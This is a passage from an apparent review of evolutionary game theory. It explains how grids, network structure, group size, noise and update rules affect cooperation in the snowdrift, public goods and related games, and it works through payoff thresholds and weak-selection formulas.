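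The grid had a more reliable effect in the stag hunt, where it increased cooperation under every rule, although only slightly under one. In this game, the best reply is to do what the other player does, so cooperators in a well-mixed population win only if enough players cooperate at the start. On a grid, some areas exceed this threshold by chance even if the population as a whole does not, and cooperation can spread from there.

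Roca and colleagues trace this effect to triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. With triangles, a player who has just joined a cluster tends to have several of its members as neighbours. On the eight-neighbour grid, about 43% of the pairs of a player's neighbours are connected. On the four-neighbour grid none are, and the results were close to those on random networks.

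Adding triangles to a network does not always increase cooperation. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, rewired networks to change the proportion of triangles while keeping every player's number of neighbours the same. When half the players cooperated at the start, fully ordered networks ended up with more cooperators than fully random ones, but the share of cooperators did not always rise steadily from random to ordered networks. When only 10% cooperated at the start, cooperators survived in a larger proportion of runs on random networks than on ordered ones. This is partly because an isolated cooperator near a newly formed cluster can harm it, as the stray cooperators did in Kitts and colleagues' simulations.

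### The snowdrift game

The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes two people stuck in a car behind a snowdrift, each of whom can shovel or stay inside. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each of them and clearing the road costs 2. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets 3. If only one shovels, that person gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. The best reply to someone who stays inside is therefore to shovel. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies coexist, with two-thirds of players cooperating at these payoffs.

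Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, although it helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. In their simulations, the grid increased cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low, but at medium and high costs there were fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population.

Clusters in the snowdrift game also look different. EvoLudo describes them as small and filament-like, and attributes this to the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours. An example on an eight-neighbour grid shows how such filaments can form. With R = 1, T = 1.6, S = 0.4 and P = 0, a well-mixed population would have 40% cooperators. On the grid, a lone cooperator scores 3.2 and the defectors around it score 1.6, so it can spread without help from other cooperators.

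Suppose the cluster has grown into a line one player wide. The cooperator at the tip scores 3.8, while the defector straight ahead of it scores 1.6 and is likely to switch. A cooperator in the middle of the line scores 4.4, but a defector alongside touches three cooperators and scores 4.8. The line therefore tends to get longer but not wider. In Nowak and May's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the tip would score 1 and the defector ahead of it would score b, which is greater than 1, so the line could not grow this way.

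In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) simulated cooperators spreading into a grid of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. When payoffs were unfavourable, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma formed compact clusters and mostly met each other. In the snowdrift game, they formed small, branching clusters and met defectors more often than cooperators.

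Cluster shape alone does not explain why the grid reduces cooperation. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli found that a grid increased cooperation in the hawk-dove game, which is equivalent to the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2004 study to the update rules, since the 1996 study used copy-the-best and the 2004 study used a rule involving chance. They also point out that the payoffs change gradually from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game, so the games alone should not make clusters suddenly behave differently at the boundary. When they used the same rule on both sides, the results also changed smoothly.

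The two explanations are compatible. At T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, a cooperator on a straight border scores 6.2 and the defector facing it scores 4.8, so blocks with straight sides can grow under copy-the-best. Random copying makes the sides ragged. A defector in a notch with five cooperating neighbours scores 8, the most any cooperator can score, and the cluster starts to break up.

### Playing with some neighbours and copying others

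In all these models, players copy the same neighbours they play with. Hauert and Szabó used different neighbours for playing and copying in their 2025 study of the donation game. Each player plays with the four nearest players but can copy only the four diagonal neighbours. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, players on white squares play only with players on black squares and copy only players on other white squares, and vice versa.

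At K = 0.5, the outcome depends on the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit:

- When c/b is above 0.041, cooperators die out on both colours.
- Between 0.007 and 0.041, cooperators survive in equal shares on the two colours.
- Between 0.002 and 0.007, one colour has more cooperators than the other, and players on the less cooperative colour earn more on average.
- Below about 0.002, the usual result is that one colour cooperates entirely and the other defects entirely. Occasionally, everyone defects.

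Extinction at the upper limit is again of the directed percolation type. At the lower limit, surprisingly, a lower cost of cooperation leads to a more unequal outcome. When all the white players cooperate, every black player receives the same benefit from its white neighbours, whatever it does itself. Black defectors are ahead of black cooperators only by the cost of helping four neighbours, which at c/b = 0.0018 is 0.0072 times the benefit from one cooperator. With K = 0.5, a black cooperator copies a black defector with probability 0.504, and a black defector copies a black cooperator with probability 0.496. The black squares therefore change almost at random, and the strategy that was more common there when white became uniform, usually defection, will probably take over.

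Before the population reaches such an end state, cooperation can repeatedly crash and recover. Most of the grid consists of regions where one colour cooperates and the other defects. Small patches where both colours defect appear along the boundaries between these regions. A patch that exceeds a critical size spreads rapidly until it meets a small cluster where both colours cooperate, which then expands into the defectors' territory. Regions where only one colour cooperates soon replace these expanding clusters. On a grid of 2,000 × 2,000 players, Hauert and Szabó saw sharp crashes followed by slow recoveries.

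## 2002 to 2011: Public goods games on grids and the effect of larger groups

The models so far all used two-player games. In 2002, Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, put the public goods game on the four-neighbour grid, with groups of five. Cooperators survived if r was above 4.526, slightly below the well-mixed threshold of 5. Just above 4.526, they lived in isolated colonies that wandered, merged and split, as in the prisoner's dilemma. As r fell towards this limit, their share fell to zero with nearly the same exponent as in that game. At high r, the last defectors wander among cooperators in small clusters, as Hauert (2005) describes in *Public goods games*. Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003), in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*, found that a spatial arrangement also helps cooperators in groups of three.

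To speed up their simulations, Szabó and Hauert counted only a player's payoff from the group centred on it. They expected this to change the results only slightly, but the effect was larger. When players add up their payoffs from all five of their groups, the thresholds for survival and takeover are the 3.74 and 5.49 mentioned earlier. Later papers use these values as benchmarks. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) gives them as the baseline without rewards, and Perc and colleagues, in their 2017 review, call conditions harsh below 3.74 and lenient above it. With single-group scoring and comparable noise, Szolnoki and Perc got a survival threshold of about 4.58, so the scoring method explains most of the gap between Szabó and Hauert's survival threshold and 3.74.

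A lone defector among cooperators shows why adding up payoffs from several groups helps cooperators. If only a player's own group counts, the defector and each of its neighbours have four contributors in their groups, but each neighbour contributes 1 and the defector contributes nothing, so the defector scores higher at any r. If all five groups count, each neighbour also belongs to three groups that contain no defector. The defector then scores 4r and each neighbour scores 23r/5 − 5, so the neighbours score higher when r is above 25/3, or about 8.33.

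### A straight border with groups of five and nine

The earlier example of a straight border, where players add up their payoffs from all their groups, extends to any r. With four neighbours, the border cooperator's groups have 18 contributors in total and those of the defector facing it have 7, so the scores are:

- for the cooperator, 18r/5 − 5
- for the defector, 7r/5

The cooperator is ahead when r is above 25/11, or about 2.27.

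With eight neighbours, each player belongs to nine groups of nine. The border cooperator has three groups with nine contributors, three with six and three with three, which makes 54. The defector has three with six, three with three and three with none, which makes 27. The scores are now:

- for the cooperator, 6r − 9
- for the defector, 3r

In groups of nine, the cooperator has the higher payoff when r is above 3. Groups of five need a lower r but a higher return per unit contributed, since r/G at the threshold is 0.45 for groups of five and 0.33 for groups of nine.

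With eight neighbours, the two players have six groups in common and get the same share from each. The cooperator's other three groups contain only cooperators and pay it r each. The defector gets nothing from its other three, which contain only defectors. The cooperator therefore earns more than the defector if 3r exceeds the 9 units it contributes.

The same reasoning works for any square group that is w players wide. The cooperator has w groups to itself that return r each, and it contributes w² units, so it is ahead when r is above w, the square root of G. In a 5 × 5 group, r must be above 5 and r/G above 0.2. In a 21 × 21 group of 441 players, r must be above 21 but r/G only above about 0.05. Quadrupling the group size doubles the r that a border cooperator needs and halves the r/G.

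### The same r or the same return per unit

Whether small or large groups do better at the border can therefore depend on whether r or r/G is held fixed. The table compares the two group sizes first at r = 2.5 and then at r/G = 0.4.

| Held fixed | G | r | r/G | Border cooperator | Defector facing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| r | 9 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
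| r/G | 5 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| r/G | 9 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 12.6 | 10.8 |

The cooperator is ahead only in the smaller groups when r is held constant across group sizes, but only in the larger groups when r/G is held constant instead.

Whether to compare group sizes at fixed r or at fixed r/G depends on the kind of public good. If the members split a sum of money, each share shrinks as the group grows, which a fixed r describes well. But an extra ship can use a lighthouse without leaving less light for the others. Each contribution is then worth the same to every member whatever the group's size, so r/G is fixed and r grows with the group.

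Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, measured how the thresholds change with group size. They used the four- and eight-neighbour grids and a grid of hexagonal cells, where each player has six neighbours, so groups have seven members. The second column of the table gives the result of the border calculation for comparison.

| G | Border cooperator ahead above | Cooperators survive above | Cooperators take over above | Survival threshold as r/G |
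|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | r = 2.27 | r = 2.4 | r = 3.1 | 0.48 |
| 7 | r = 2.88 | r = 2.75 | r = 3.75 | 0.39 |
| 9 | r = 3 | r = 3.265 | r = 4.725 | 0.36 |

Hauert and Szabó concluded that cooperation gets harder to establish as groups grow, because the thresholds for survival and takeover both rise. Dividing both thresholds by G reverses the ranking, and the takeover thresholds become 0.62, 0.54 and 0.53. The border calculation is crude, but it comes within 10% of the survival threshold at all three sizes.

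The simulations also included loners, a third type of player who stays out of the game for a small fixed income. When that income was 0.8, cooperators survived from r = 1.8 in groups of five and seven and from r = 2.03 in groups of nine, so the disadvantage of large groups at a given r almost disappeared. Loners sit along the edges of clusters, where they shield cooperators from defectors. They also reduce the number of players who share the pool. If seven members of a group of nine stay out, contributing raises each remaining player's own payoff at any r above 2.

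In these comparisons, players in larger groups also had more neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues compared games of two and five players without increasing the number of neighbours, and cooperators still survived at a lower r/G in the larger groups. The border calculation gives the same result. If the cooperator and the defector play a separate two-player game with each neighbour, the cooperator scores 7r/2 − 4 and the defector scores r/2, so the cooperator is ahead when r is above 4/3. This is a lower r than the 2.27 for groups of five, but a higher r/G, at 0.67 compared with 0.45.

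*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to seven kinds of grid with groups of four to nine. On the flat grids, players with more neighbours again needed a higher r but cooperated more at the same r/G. Part of this difference could have arisen because the noise was fixed at K = 0.1 instead of scaled with G. The fixed noise cannot explain all of it, since the ranking was similar when players counted their payoff from only one group.

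The number of neighbours is only part of the explanation. Three- and four-dimensional grids, where players have six and eight neighbours, did not fit the pattern. Flores and colleagues also compared the square grid with the kagome lattice, which is made of triangles and hexagons and also gives each player four neighbours. Neighbouring players always share another neighbour on the kagome lattice but never on the square grid. The kagome lattice had more cooperators when players counted one group, but the square grid had more when they counted all five.

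### Why cooperators need more than 2.27

In the standard model with groups of five, cooperators die out at any r below 3.74, although they outscore defectors at a straight border once r exceeds 2.27. Part of the reason is that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, borders do not stay straight when players update one at a time. Suppose r = 2.5 and a single defector on the border switches to cooperating, which creates a bump. Its five groups have only 12 contributors in total, so it scores 1. The defectors on either side of it now each have 9 contributors across their groups and score 4.5. If the new cooperator compares itself with one of them, it will probably switch back. The cooperators behind those two defectors score 5, so the bump can also widen, but the advance is no longer certain.

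If a cooperator's five groups have n more contributors in total than a defector's, the cooperator earns more when nr/5 is greater than 5, or r is above 25/n. At the straight border, n is 11. For the new cooperator on the bump and the defector beside it, n is 3, so the defector earns more until r reaches 8.33.

Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, simulated this game without noise. A player copied a randomly chosen neighbour only if that neighbour was a cooperator with at least as high a score as its own or a defector with a higher one. On a grid of 90,000 players, the share of cooperators stayed constant over ranges of r and jumped at 25/7, 25/6, 5 and 25/3. Alfaro and Sanjuán attribute the first jump, at about 3.57, to an irregular border where the cooperator has 16 contributors in its groups and the defector facing it has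 9. Because 3.57 is close to 3.74, irregular borders account for most of the difference between 2.27 and 3.74.

Noise raises the threshold value of r further, because defectors then sometimes replace cooperators who earn more than they do. Szolnoki and colleagues found that in groups of five, the threshold rises with every increase in noise.

Cooperation must also survive the early rounds after a random start, when most clusters are small. To find how large a cluster must be to survive, Flores and colleagues placed one in a grid of defectors 1,000 times for each size, with r = 4 and almost no noise. On the square grid, clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. Above that, survival became more likely with size up to nine cooperators, which form a full 3×3 block, and adding more generally made no further difference. On the kagome lattice, survival levelled off at five cooperators.

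When half the players cooperated at the start, the random mixture contained enough large clusters for cooperators to survive on the square grid. They settled at about 54% there and 22% on the kagome lattice. When only 10% cooperated at the start, large clusters were rare. Cooperators then died out on the square grid but could still survive on the kagome lattice, where they don't need large clusters.

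Hauert and Szabó's threshold of 2.4 for groups of five is much lower than 3.74, even though their players also updated one at a time. Their simulations differed in ways that probably favoured cooperators: players never copied a lower score, they compared themselves with their neighbours instead of one random neighbour, and 80% of them started as cooperators. Thresholds from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but the effect of group size within each paper is more reliable.

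### Noise and overlapping groups

In two-player games on the four-neighbour grid, such as the donation game, cooperators do best with a moderate amount of noise. Szolnoki and colleagues found that when games are played in groups of five on the same grid, cooperators do best with the least noise.

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to overlapping groups. The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, but in the five-player game two neighbours of the same player share groups and affect each other's payoffs, which has a similar effect to adding triangles. They tested this explanation on a triangular grid, where each player has six neighbours, many of them already connected to each other. If overlapping groups act like triangles, they should make little difference there. As predicted, less noise helped cooperators in both pairs and groups of seven, and only the thresholds changed. Random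 networks with four neighbours per player, which have almost no triangles, behaved like the square grid.

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, used equations to derive some of these limits, where earlier work had relied on simulations. They sorted players by strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate. With four neighbours, this gives ten types, from a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours to a defector with four. An equation for each type describes how its share changes as players and their neighbours switch strategy. The method is more accurate than tracking only pairs of neighbours, but it assumes an infinite random network without short loops, so it does not describe the square grid exactly.

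In the main model, players count only their payoff from the group centred on them. Without noise, cooperators survive when r is above 2.5. As noise becomes very strong, this threshold approaches 5, and cooperators and defectors no longer coexist above or below it. The network then gives cooperators no advantage over a well-mixed population. Very strong noise corresponds to the limit of weak selection, for which exact thresholds are known on many other networks. Simulations with 100,000 players on a random network also gave thresholds of 2.5 and 5.

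Flores and colleagues found that, with the same scoring and almost no noise, cooperators on the square grid die out at any r below 5, twice the threshold on the random network. They explain that defectors invade clusters of cooperators more often than the clusters expand. Szabó and Hauert found a lower threshold on this grid, 4.526, at K = 0.1, which suggests that some noise helps cooperators when each player's score comes from only one group, as it does in games between pairs.

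Takiguchi and Nemoto also applied their method to players who add up their payoffs from all their groups. Without noise, the outcome can change only at values of r equal to 25 divided by a whole number, as in Alfaro and Sanjuán's simulations on the grid. When r is between 25/4 and 25/3, lone defectors wander and merge as they do in the prisoner's dilemma at low b, so their number falls slowly.

Szolnoki and colleagues had classified this range as full cooperation. Takiguchi and Nemoto argue that defectors persist there if there is no noise. On a finite network the last defector keeps wandering, and on an infinite network many defectors never meet. Even a little noise removes them, because a lone defector sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less. This explains how cooperators can take over when r is above 5.49 in the standard model, even though a lone defector earns more than its neighbours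 until r reaches 8.33. At low r, however, noise makes it harder for cooperators to survive.

### Groups of up to 445 players

In pairwise games, a grid usually behaves more like a well-mixed population as the number of neighbours grows, because each player interacts with so many others. Szolnoki and Perc tested whether this also happens in the public goods game, with groups of 5 to 445 players. At the largest size, each player added up its payoffs from 445 games. The simulations kept K/G at 0.1, used grids 400 to 1,600 players wide and ran for up to ten million time steps.

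The r/G at which cooperators died out fell sharply as groups grew, with no trend back towards the well-mixed value of 1. It fell most when players could copy only their four nearest neighbours, less when they could copy anyone in the group centred on them, and least when they could copy anyone in any of their groups.

Szolnoki and Perc suggest another interpretation of this ranking, which is that cooperators do better when there is less overlap between the players who affect someone's payoff and the players whom that person may copy. For pairwise games, however, Hisashi Ohtsuki, Nowak and Jorge Pacheco had found in 2007 that cooperation declined as this overlap shrank.

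Szolnoki and Perc then let players earn payoffs only from the group centred on them. Large groups still lowered the required r/G if players copied nearest neighbours or members of that group. If players could copy anyone in any of their groups, there was an optimal group size beyond which the required r/G rose again, but even in the largest groups it stayed below the 0.915 that groups of five needed. In this last variant, a player can copy everyone in the group that determines its payoff, and also some players outside it. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that large groups help most when some of the players who affect a player's payoff are too far away to be copied.

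All these results are in terms of r/G, and comparing group sizes by r gives very different results. In one run with 301 players per group, Szolnoki and Perc set r/G to 0.24, which means that r was about 72 and each unit contributed turned into about 72 units. Cooperators still died out, whereas in groups of five they can survive once r is above 3.74. Szolnoki and Perc write that large groups are better suited to providing public goods when conditions are unfavourable, and they cite laboratory groups of 40 and 100 that did better than groups of 4 and 10. Their simulations support this if unfavourable conditions mean a low return to each member, but small groups do much better if they mean a low r.

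Cooperators also died out in different ways in the two runs. With groups of five and r/G = 0.74, defectors advanced steadily along the borders until no cooperators were left. With groups of 301, clusters of cooperators first expanded into the defectors' territory and seemed certain to win. But once defectors became rare, they started to earn much more, so they spread through the clusters and took over.

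Szolnoki and Perc measured this reversal with groups of 445, r/G = 0.6 and copying from any group. They started from a prepared pattern instead of a random mixture and averaged 50 runs. The share of cooperators rose substantially and then fell to zero, whereas with groups of five and r/G = 0.7 it fell from the beginning. With the large groups, defectors nearly disappeared and then recovered, as cooperators do in most spatial games.

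The scores in a 21 × 21 square group, which is almost as large, suggest how both phases can happen at the same r. With r/G = 0.6, r is about 265. A cooperator on a straight border outscores the defector facing it by more than 5,000, so blocks of cooperators easily push back blocks of defectors. But a lone defector among cooperators gets nearly the full return from all 441 of its groups and contributes nothing. It outscores even the best-placed cooperator by 176, which is four times the noise K, so a cooperator that compares itself with this defector copies it with a probability of 98%.

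Whenever r is below G, a lone defector earns more than every cooperator on the grid, whatever the group size. In small groups, its first imitators are right next to it and reduce its payoff. When players can copy across long distances, new defectors can appear far from the first one, where they reduce each other's payoffs less. According to Szolnoki and Perc, this recovery of rare defectors is the main reason very large groups cannot sustain cooperation at an even lower r/G.

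## 2005 to 2025: Networks and exact conditions for cooperation

Most of the thresholds so far come from simulations, and each applies only to the grid, noise and scoring that produced it. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived a threshold that applies to many networks. In the donation game, selection favours cooperation if the benefit divided by the cost is greater than each player's number of neighbours (b/c > k).

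The rule assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify this by saying that the game is only one of many factors that influence an individual's success.

### Why the ratio must exceed the number of neighbours

Each player plays the donation game with all k of its neighbours. Its fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is small. With w = 0.01, a payoff of 6 gives a fitness of 1.05 and a payoff of 5 gives 1.04.

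Strategies spread by "death-birth" updating. At each step a random player dies, and a neighbour's strategy fills the empty site, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. Equivalently, a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for successful ones. Unlike under the Fermi rule, the player's own score has no effect.

Copying puts players with the same strategy next to each other, and it is possible to work out by how much. Suppose for now that payoffs have no effect. A defector that becomes a cooperator has just copied a cooperating neighbour. It therefore forms one new pair of cooperators with that neighbour, plus one with each cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours. A cooperator that becomes a defector has just copied a defecting neighbour, so the pairs it breaks up all involve its other k − 1 neighbours. Both kinds of switch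 are equally common, so the number of pairs stays steady when

1 + (cooperators among a defector's other neighbours) = (cooperators among a cooperator's other neighbours).

On average, a cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a defector does, for any k. This remains a good approximation under weak selection because the local arrangement settles much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes.

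Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site. The site's previous occupant treated them both the same, so only their other neighbours affect the difference in their payoffs. The cooperator receives b from one more neighbour than the defector, but loses c for each of its k neighbours. The difference is therefore b − kc, and the cooperator is ahead when b/c > k.

With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation does well with four neighbours but not with eight. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator with four neighbours has on average two cooperators among the other three, and a defector has one. The cooperator scores 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 and the defector scores 5. With eight neighbours, the averages are four and three, so the cooperator scores 5 × 4 − 8 = 12 and the defector scores 15. The cooperator still gains 5 from having one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, but its cost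 has doubled from 4 to 8.

The derivation assumes a very large network without loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on rings, grids and several kinds of random network with 100 or 500 players, using a million runs for each estimate. The simulated thresholds were somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller populations. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) later gave a formula that implies thresholds of about 4.3 for four neighbours and 9.3 for eight when there are 100 players. With 500 players, the thresholds fall to about 4.05 and 8.2.

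The rule also depends on how players update. If a player may keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its fitness, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating, where a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. The competitors are neighbours, so a defector competing with a cooperator also receives that cooperator's help. This cancels the benefit the cooperator gets from its one extra cooperating neighbour, leaving the cooperator with only the costs.

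Under the Fermi rule, players also compare their payoffs with those of direct neighbours. This fits Hauert and Szabó's finding that the highest cost at which cooperators survive falls to zero as noise becomes very strong, which is the weak-selection limit.

### A better chance of takeover

Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. If payoffs have no effect, a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over with probability 1/N. Selection "favours" cooperation if payoffs raise this probability above 1/N. In a population of 100, a cooperator with a 1.2% chance of taking over is favoured, even though defectors win in nearly 99 out of 100 runs. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* extends the definition to any starting pattern, where selection favours cooperation if the n initial cooperators take over with probability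 greater than n/N.

The grid simulations tested whether cooperators were still present after a long run, usually starting with a large share of them. Cooperators can meet this criterion by coexisting with defectors indefinitely. Ohtsuki and colleagues mention another criterion, which van Baalen and Rand used in a model with empty sites: whether a few cooperators can increase in number among defectors. Without migration, this requires b/c > k²/(k − 1), or 5.33 with four neighbours, so a ratio of 5 would satisfy the takeover rule but not this one.

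Clusters also form differently under weak selection. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, they result from random copying and look the same whatever the game, though they still influence which strategy wins. Weak-selection formulas therefore cannot describe a collapse in which defectors destroy most clusters and leave only the sturdiest ones to grow.

### Thresholds for groups

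Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse*, derived a similar condition for the public goods game with death-birth updating and the usual overlapping groups of k + 1 players. Selection favours cooperation if

r > G²/(G + 2).

The reasoning for pairs also explains this formula if we compare the contributions in all G groups of a cooperator with those in the groups of a defector competing for the same site. The cooperator contributes one unit to each of its G groups. Its one extra cooperating neighbour contributes to two of them, the group centred on the cooperator and the group centred on that neighbour. The effects of more distant players and of the group that both competitors belong to cancel out on average. The cooperator's groups therefore contain G + 2 more contributions than the defector's, each worth r/G. Since the cooperator has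 contributed G units itself, it does better than the defector when r(G + 2)/G is greater than G.

Simulations by Li and colleagues on random networks of 400 players agreed well with the formula. However, the derivation ignores triangles, which are common on many grids. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, derived exact weak-selection thresholds that include them. For death-birth updating in a very large population, their condition simplifies to

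r > G²/(G + 2 + t),

where t is the number of neighbours that two neighbouring players have in common, on average. On the four-neighbour grid t is 0, on the eight-neighbour grid it is 3, and for groups that form a 5 × 5 square it is 12. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, give the same thresholds for groups of five and nine.

| G | Threshold r without triangles | r/G | Threshold r on the square grid | r/G |
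|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 7.36 | 0.82 | 5.79 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 23.15 | 0.93 | 16.03 | 0.64 |

In networks without triangles, the threshold values of r and r/G both rise with group size, so cooperation is easier in small groups on either measure. The network then adds only two contributions to a cooperator's advantage, and these matter less as the group grows. On the square grid, the threshold r still rises, but r/G falls as groups grow from five to nine and then stays close to 0.64, because larger neighbourhoods overlap more and t grows with G.

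In the simulations with strong selection, by contrast, r/G at the threshold kept falling as groups grew. Cluster shape probably explains much of the difference. At a straight border, the cooperator's groups receive 11 more contributions in total than the defector's when G = 5, 27 more when G = 9 and 125 more when G = 25. The weak-selection averages on the same grids are 7, 14 and 39. Strong selection can maintain compact blocks, whose advantage grows faster than group size, while clusters under weak selection are too ragged for their advantage to grow that fast.

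The threshold also depends on the update rule. For groups of five on the grid, Wang and Szolnoki's formula gives a threshold of 3.57 under death-birth updating and 3.95 if players can also keep their own strategy. The threshold approaches 5 as players become more reluctant to change strategy. Wang and Su find that with pairwise copying, as in the Fermi rule, the threshold is 5 for groups of five and 9 for groups of nine, the same as in a large well-mixed population. The survival threshold of 3.74 in the standard simulations is not directly comparable to 3.57, because the two come from different update rules. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators need a much lower r with strong selection than with weak selection.

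All this assumes that every contribution is worth the same. Li and colleagues also studied groups in which each contribution adds a little more or less than the one before. If each adds 5% less, the threshold rises with the number of neighbours even faster than in the standard game. If each adds 5% more, the threshold rises at first and then falls, so medium-sized groups are the worst for cooperation. In a group with many cooperators, later contributions become very valuable, with the twentieth worth about two and a half times as much as the first.

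### Groups smaller than the neighbourhood

Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, separated group size from the number of neighbours by letting each player form groups of n with only some of its k neighbours. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, the threshold becomes

r > kn/(k + n − 1).

A cooperator again has one extra cooperating neighbour, who now takes part in a fraction (n − 1)/k of its groups. With eight neighbours and groups of five, this fraction is one half. The cooperator gets back r/5 from the unit it contributes and, on average, another r/10 from the extra neighbour's unit. It does better than a defector when the sum exceeds 1, which requires r > 3.33. For groups of two, the condition reduces to b/c > k.

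In the standard model, players with eight neighbours and groups of nine need an r of 7.36 if triangles are ignored. Han and colleagues reduce this to 3.33 by using smaller groups and leaving out the groups centred on a player's neighbours, in which players interact with others two steps away. If all eight neighbours join the group but players still count only games among direct neighbours, the formula gives 4.5, so most of the drop comes from leaving out the neighbours' groups.

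Under the Fermi rule with strong selection, counting only one group instead raised the threshold on the four-neighbour grid. Under death-birth updating, two players competing for a site both belong to the group centred on it, so a cooperator's contribution to that group helps its competitor as much as it helps the cooperator.

With the number of neighbours fixed at eight, the threshold for r rises from 1.78 in groups of two to 3.33 in groups of five and 4.5 in groups of nine. The corresponding return per unit contributed, r/G, falls from 0.89 to 0.67 and then 0.5. Smaller groups therefore need a lower r but a higher r/G, as Szolnoki and colleagues also found in simulations of groups of two and five.

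Han and colleagues checked their threshold by solving the equation they had derived it from. In their example with eight neighbours and groups of five, cooperation took over at r = 3.34 and died out at r = 3.33. This check confirms the algebra but does not test the assumption that the network has no triangles. The eight-neighbour grid in their example has many triangles.

Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, show how much triangles can matter in a different game, the volunteer's dilemma. One cooperator is enough to give everyone in the group a benefit B, and each cooperator pays a cost C. In a large well-mixed population, selection favours cooperation if B/C exceeds the group size. An approximation that ignores loops gave slightly lower thresholds on networks, for example 8.8 instead of 9 when each player has eight neighbours.

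Simulations of 100 players supported the approximation on random networks. On grids, and on rings where players are linked to several others on each side, the thresholds were higher than predicted. With six or more neighbours, the thresholds were also higher than in a well-mixed population, so the spatial arrangement made cooperation harder.

A likely reason is that a second volunteer in the same group lowers its own payoff but adds nothing, so clustering volunteers together wastes their contributions. In the standard public goods game, by contrast, every contribution adds the same amount. Peña and colleagues note that for such games, under death-birth updating and weak selection, a network is always better for cooperation than a well-mixed population of the same size.

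### Hubs

In the models so far, every player has the same number of neighbours, but many real networks have a few hubs with far more than most. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that such networks greatly help cooperators. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that they found this under strong selection and that it held across several social dilemmas.

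Hubs can help cooperation because they play more games. In Nowak and May's game with b = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 20 cooperating neighbours scores 20, while a defector with four neighbours scores at most 6. The hub's neighbours tend to copy it, which raises its score further. A defecting hub in the same position scores 30 and its neighbours also copy it, but each new defector lowers its score, and a cooperator may eventually be able to replace it. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) argue that an uneven network also changes the game itself, because it breaks the symmetry between players.

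Under weak selection, hubs usually make cooperation harder in the population as a whole. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) found that a single cooperator is more likely to take over if it starts with many neighbours, but a random player is rarely a hub. Wang and colleagues compared networks with the same average number of neighbours and found that cooperation needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when that number varied more between players. They averaged each player's payoff over its games, so hubs did not score more just by playing more games.

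Wang and colleagues reversed this effect by making each tie weaker the more neighbours its two players had, so that ties between hubs were the weakest. Players then interacted less with the hubs and copied them less often. In a well-known network of 34 members of a karate club, the required benefit-to-cost ratio fell from 7.35 to 3.68. With these weights, the more uneven networks had lower thresholds than regular ones, in both pairwise and group games.

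They also calculated thresholds for nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players. With equal ties, 42% of the networks favoured cooperation in the public goods game at an r below the average group size, compared with 76% with the new weights. The calculation is approximate, but it was usually within about 5% of simulations or exact results.

Researchers derive exact thresholds for uneven networks by tracing each player's strategy back through the chain of neighbours it was copied from. The more recently two players' chains meet in a common ancestor, the more likely the players are to share a strategy. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) used the time back to this meeting to study networks where ties differ in strength but add up to the same total for every player. Their threshold replaces k, the number of neighbours, with an "effective degree" that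 accounts for the strength of ties.

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, extended the method to group games on any network with equal ties. One of their main examples is the star, a network in which many leaves are each linked only to a central hub. Selection never favours cooperation on a star in the donation game, but it does in the public goods game if r is above 4.

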